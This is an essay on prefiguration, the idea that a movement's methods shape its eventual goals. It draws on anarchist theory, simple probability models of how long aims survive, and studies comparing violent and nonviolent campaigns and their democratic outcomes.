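Prefiguration is the practice of pursuing a social goal only by means that already embody it. Anarchists who want a society without rulers, for example, try to organise without rulers now. In *Means and Ends*, Baker (2019) argues that people often mistake the anarchist objection to seizing state power for an abstract moral one. The anarchists she discusses thought seizing the state wouldn't work.

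Anarchists argued that people change themselves as they change the world. Workers who go on strike may win better wages, but they also learn to organise, become readier to stand up to their boss and form bonds with one another. The society anarchists wanted would need many people with these abilities. They would have to run workplaces and towns through councils, which involves drafting proposals that others will support, taking minutes and stopping a few members from doing all the talking. People living under capitalism would have to acquire these abilities during the struggle. If they spent the struggle obeying a central committee, they would learn to obey instead. The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta compared such people to a traveller who takes a wrong turning and ends up wherever the road leads. Baker's *Means And Ends*, a 2023 history of the movement between 1868 and 1939, finds the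 same theory behind anarchists' views on trade unions, reforms and the state.

Franks (2019), in *Anarchism and Ethics*, treats prefiguration as a core value of all social anarchism but defends it through virtue ethics. He thinks each social activity has its own norms, which its participants are usually best placed to work out. For example, a politics seminar needs people to air controversial opinions, whereas racist remarks in a gardening class only disrupt it. On this approach, a fair and friendly cooperative is valuable for the virtues its members exercise there, even if no revolution follows. That is a good reason to join one, but someone who mainly wants the revolution still needs Baker's causal claim to be true.

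The obvious reply is that some goals can only be reached by means that don't resemble them. Surgeons cut people open to make them well. The Allied armies of the Second World War ran on orders and killed on a vast scale, and much of Western Europe got its elections back. There is also a little evidence from campaigns for secession. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, which covers 1900 to 2006, reports that four of 41 violent campaigns for secession succeeded, which is a poor record, but that no nonviolent ones did.

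Means that resemble the goal can also lead away from it. In 2006 a mainly nonviolent movement in Thailand helped to oust the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. Waging Nonviolence (2018) recounts that his supporters and opponents then took turns protesting in the streets for years, which badly weakened the country's politics and economy, and that the army took over in 2014. Crowds of citizens demanding a change of government look democratic, but both sides were also getting used to overturning results they disliked. Baker's argument is about what an activity trains people to do, and the activity's resemblance to the goal is only a rough guide to that.

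### How methods change goals

Critics of ruthless means often say that power corrupts, which conflates several processes that can happen separately. One is that people's actions change their own habits and values. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that the "habit of commanding" gives people contempt for the masses and an exaggerated sense of their own worth. He expected this even of workers, who would stop being workers once they governed. His French contemporary Élisée Reclus thought socialists in office would gradually change, and would betray the cause while telling themselves they were advancing it.

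The change can also be for the better. Bethke and Pinckney (2019), in *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy*, describe the movement that removed Ferdinand Marcos from power in the Philippines in 1986. Many of its leaders were established politicians who simply wanted to compete for office again. Three years of nonviolent opposition convinced many of them to run campaigns without the usual bribery and intimidation. But people's values may change more slowly than Bakunin thought, since the police recruits in Bardi and colleagues' study showed no clear change after nine months.

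A method can also change a movement's goals by selecting who becomes a leader, even if nobody's character changes. Suppose 10 per cent of a party's members enjoy giving orders, and the party's way of working makes them three times as likely as other members to win each promotion. The ratio of people who enjoy giving orders to people who don't starts at 1 to 9 and triples with each round of promotions. After three rounds it is 27 to 9, so three quarters of the leaders enjoy giving orders. Bethke and Pinckney think selection also affects who joins, since people who dislike violence and prefer consensus are more likely to take part in nonviolent campaigns.

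Organisations may come to serve their own survival. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even a socialist party needs full-time officials, who acquire skills other members lack and depend on the party for their living. These officials become reluctant to do anything that might get the party banned. Three years later, Germany's Social Democrats voted to fund the kind of war they had long promised to oppose. Fear for the party was probably one reason, though many of them also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia.

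In a 1940 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a related change that he called the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy rewards officials for following rules, so they come to treat the rules as ends in themselves. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot on Richard Byrd's expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because the expedition, which was itself American, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. But it isn't always bad for an organization to outlive its original goal. The foundation that had paid for the American polio vaccine began working on birth defects once the vaccine worked, and its donors may well have approved.

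Finally, methods change what other people want and expect. Bakunin thought that power corrupted those who held it, and that it also corrupted those who had to submit to it, because they learned to defer. Bethke and Pinckney give a more hopeful example from Benin, where civil society groups helped to draft a new constitution after a nonviolent transition in 1991. In 2006 and 2016, citizens protested against attempts to let the president serve a third term. A movement's leaders might keep their own goals and still fail because their methods have taught others to expect force or fraud.

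### The survival calculation

Small risks of losing a goal add up over time. If a movement keeps its aim each year with probability *p*, and each year's risk is independent of the others, the probability that it still has the aim after *t* years is

S(t) = pᵗ

With *p* = 0.95, the aim survives 20 years with probability 0.36 and 50 years with probability 0.08. A leader planning the next year could reasonably ignore a 5 per cent risk. But to have an even chance of keeping the aim for 50 years, the movement would have to cut the annual risk to about 1.4 per cent.

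The model underestimates how many movements keep their aim over long periods if some are more likely to keep it than others. Suppose that half of them keep their aim with probability 0.99 each year and the other half with probability 0.91. The average in the first year is still 0.95, but the less stable movements tend to lose their aim early, so the more stable ones make up a growing share of those that still have it. After 50 years, about 31 per cent of all the movements still have their aim, compared with 8 per cent in the simple calculation.

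It misleads even more when an institution can correct drift. Suppose a party has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its aim and, once it has lost it, a 20 per cent chance each year of recovering it, perhaps because the members elect new leaders. In the long run, losses and recoveries balance. If *h* is the probability that the party has its aim, then 0.05*h* = 0.2(1 − *h*), so *h* = 0.8. But recovery requires people who still want the original aim. If the members have changed along with their leaders, and the chance of recovery is only 1 per cent a year, *h* falls to about 17 per cent.

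The calculation also counts every change of aim as a loss. A party that stops wanting to nationalise corner shops after seeing that this leads to queues may have learned something, as Dewey would expect.

Some aims do last. In 1975 Indonesia invaded East Timor, where an armed movement resisted from the mountains until the Indonesian army almost destroyed it. According to *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, a network set up to support the guerrillas became the main force behind a nonviolent campaign from 1988, and East Timor became independent in 2002. In the simple model, an aim has only a 25 per cent chance of lasting those 27 years. But independence is easy to recognise, and almost 80 per cent of voters supported it in 1999. People can much more easily persuade themselves that they are still pursuing an aim like "a society without domination".

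### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) provides the best-known evidence on how methods affect outcomes. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. The table gives some of its results as reported by Bartkowski (2017), an adviser to an organisation that supports research on nonviolent conflict.

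| Outcome | After nonviolent campaigns | After violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy five years after a success | 57% | 6% |
| Democracy five years after a failure | 35% | 4% |
| Civil war within ten years | 28% | 42% |

Countries were more likely to be democracies after a failed nonviolent campaign than after a successful violent one. Perhaps taking part in protests changes people even when the protests fail. But the countries may also have differed from the start, because people are more likely to take up arms against a government that shoots protesters.

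Suppose democracy follows 70 per cent of campaigns in countries favourable to it and 5 per cent in all others, whatever the campaigns' method. If 80 of 100 nonviolent campaigns and 20 of 100 violent ones take place in favourable countries, democracy follows 57 of the nonviolent campaigns and 18 of the violent ones. Differences between countries could therefore produce a large gap even if method had no effect. But they could explain the whole gap, with a violent figure of 6, only if violent campaigns were so concentrated in unfavourable countries that just one or two of the 100 took place in favourable ones.

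Chenoweth and Stephan took many of their violent cases from lists of wars, one of which included only wars with at least a thousand battle deaths. Their figures therefore compare mass protest with something close to civil war, and don't show what happens when a mostly peaceful crowd throws stones.

Bethke and Pinckney made a more careful comparison of 101 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1945 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns had brought about 41 of these transitions and violent campaigns only four. Elites led the other 56, which had no resistance campaign. A year before the transition, the countries with nonviolent campaigns and the rest both averaged about 0.32 on a scale of democratic quality from 0 to 1. A year after it, the nonviolent group averaged 0.65 and the rest averaged 0.51. The 0.14 difference was mainly in freedom of expression and freedom to form associations.

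Comparing improvements removes the effect of any lasting difference between countries, such as a long democratic tradition. Bethke and Pinckney also matched countries on income, urbanisation, past instability, previous military rule and the number of democratic neighbours. They could not rule out the effect of a change that coincided with the campaign, such as a split in the ruling party that both encouraged protest and made reform easier. The sample includes only countries that became democracies, so it leaves out campaigns that ended in a new dictatorship, as Iran's did in 1979. Only four cases were violent, so the study mostly compares protest with reform from above.

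Other work suggests that the difference lasts. *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (2016) finds that democracies survive substantially longer if they began with a nonviolent campaign. Bartkowski gives average survival times of 47 years after nonviolent campaigns, nine after transitions with no popular resistance and five after violent campaigns. If the risk of collapse were constant, these averages would correspond to annual risks of about 2, 11 and 20 per cent. But the 47-year figure must be partly an extrapolation, because most of the democracies that began with nonviolent campaigns were younger than that when the study appeared.

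In *How Civil Resistance Improves Inclusive Democracy*, Bogati, Firawati and colleagues looked for the processes responsible, beginning with Peru and Uruguay, which both negotiated their way out of military rule in the early 1980s. Unions and students pushed the transition forward in Uruguay, where women and Afro-Uruguayans went on organising and gained influence. Peru's elites managed the transition among themselves and left out much of the population. Across transitions from 1945 to 2014, they found that civil resistance was associated with larger gains for women, poorer people and excluded ethnic groups, as well as more women in parliament and more protest afterwards. This supports the idea that methods affect who gains influence and what the public learns to do, though it doesn't show that any leader's values changed.

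Recent reassessments have weakened the original claim that nonviolent campaigns are much more likely to succeed. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) argues that historians tend to overlook nonviolent campaigns that fail, since a failed protest attracts less attention than a failed war. A critic had already listed 13 campaigns missing from the South American data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one nonviolent failure was enough, on average, to overturn the main statistical result. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reports that the book misstated some results and that others depend on debatable modelling choices. It stresses that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and the percentages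 in the table above predate these corrections.

These criticisms are mostly about whether campaigns succeed, and less about what kind of society follows. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, studied the link between campaigns and democracy directly, using different data for 1900 to 2019. They found that mass mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with no clear effect before or after. They found no link between violent campaigns and democracy in any period.

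It seems fairly safe to conclude that armed campaigns rarely lead to democracy, but it is much less certain how much of this is due to their use of violence. The studies also measure democracy rather than whether movements kept their own goals, and revolutionaries who fought for a one-party state and got one may have kept theirs.

### Counting the change as a cost

A consequentialist can accept everything the anarchists say about habits and count the resulting tyrants as a bad consequence of seizing the state, as Mill counted an act's effects on character. Baker's anarchists would largely agree, since they argued that the state was the wrong means to their goal.

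Suppose a group wants a free society to exist in 20 years. A coup has a 60 per cent chance of bringing the group to power, but the group's aim would then survive each year with probability 0.90. A mass movement has only a 30 per cent chance, but the aim would survive each year with probability 0.98. The chance of both winning and keeping the aim for 20 years is 0.6 × 0.90²⁰ = 0.07 for the coup and 0.3 × 0.98²⁰ = 0.20 for the movement, so the group should build the movement.

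Franks might object to how the group is deciding, because he thinks that people who impose universal principles on an activity from outside risk becoming its managers. A committee that calculates how much obedience will damage its members has already put itself above them. This is a fair warning about committees, but the members could do the calculation together. The more serious difficulty is that they would need accurate numbers. If the coup's annual figure were 0.95 instead of 0.90, its score would rise to 0.22 and it would become the preferred option.

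### Can anyone estimate the effect in advance?

It would take many years to learn whether an organisation's yearly chance of keeping its aims was 0.95 or 0.90. Among 20 similar organisations, researchers would expect one to lose its aims in the first year at 0.95 and two at 0.90, a difference that chance could easily hide. After ten years, they would expect about 12 to have kept their aims at 0.95 and seven at 0.90, but the group would have had to choose by then. The past may also be a poor guide. Dahl and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but only 34 per cent after 2010, so an organiser who relied on the earlier record would have been far too hopeful.

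People can sometimes foresee the direction of a change without knowing its size. Decades before the Russian Revolution, Bakunin predicted that a workers' state would perpetuate itself instead of withering away, and Malatesta expected such a state to become the rule of a party over the people and of a handful of men over the party. They were right about the Soviet Union. Reclus and other anarchists made the same prediction about socialists who won elections, but it was less accurate. Sweden's Social Democrats governed almost without a break from 1932 to 1976 and left office when they lost. The prediction was perhaps half right about them, since by then they had largely given up on abolishing capitalism.

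The Swedish party had to face voters and rivals it didn't control. Outside checks like these are one condition under which planners can reasonably treat means and ends as separate. They work best when the checkers can remove the people they check. Different checks suit different dangers. Term limits give leaders less time to get used to command. Choosing some officers by lot prevents ambitious people from winning every promotion, and a fixed closing date makes it harder for an organisation to continue for its own sake.

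Treating means and ends as separate is also a fair approximation when the action is short. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office when they were supposed to. But a time limit protects an aim only while somebody can enforce it. In 82 BC Sulla took the office with no time limit, after marching on the city with an army.

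Reversible actions are safer too, but ending a policy does not always undo its effects. The day-care centres in Haifa dropped their fine for late pickups after a few months, and parents kept arriving late. A government that suspends elections for a year can hold them the next year, but its opponents may have concluded in the meantime that they need weapons. People who adopt a method should therefore ask what others will have learned from it by the time they stop using it.

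A revolutionary dictatorship that promises to abolish itself once the danger has passed meets none of these conditions. Its leaders set no date, shut down the newspapers and parties that could hold them to their promise, and decide for themselves whether the danger is over.
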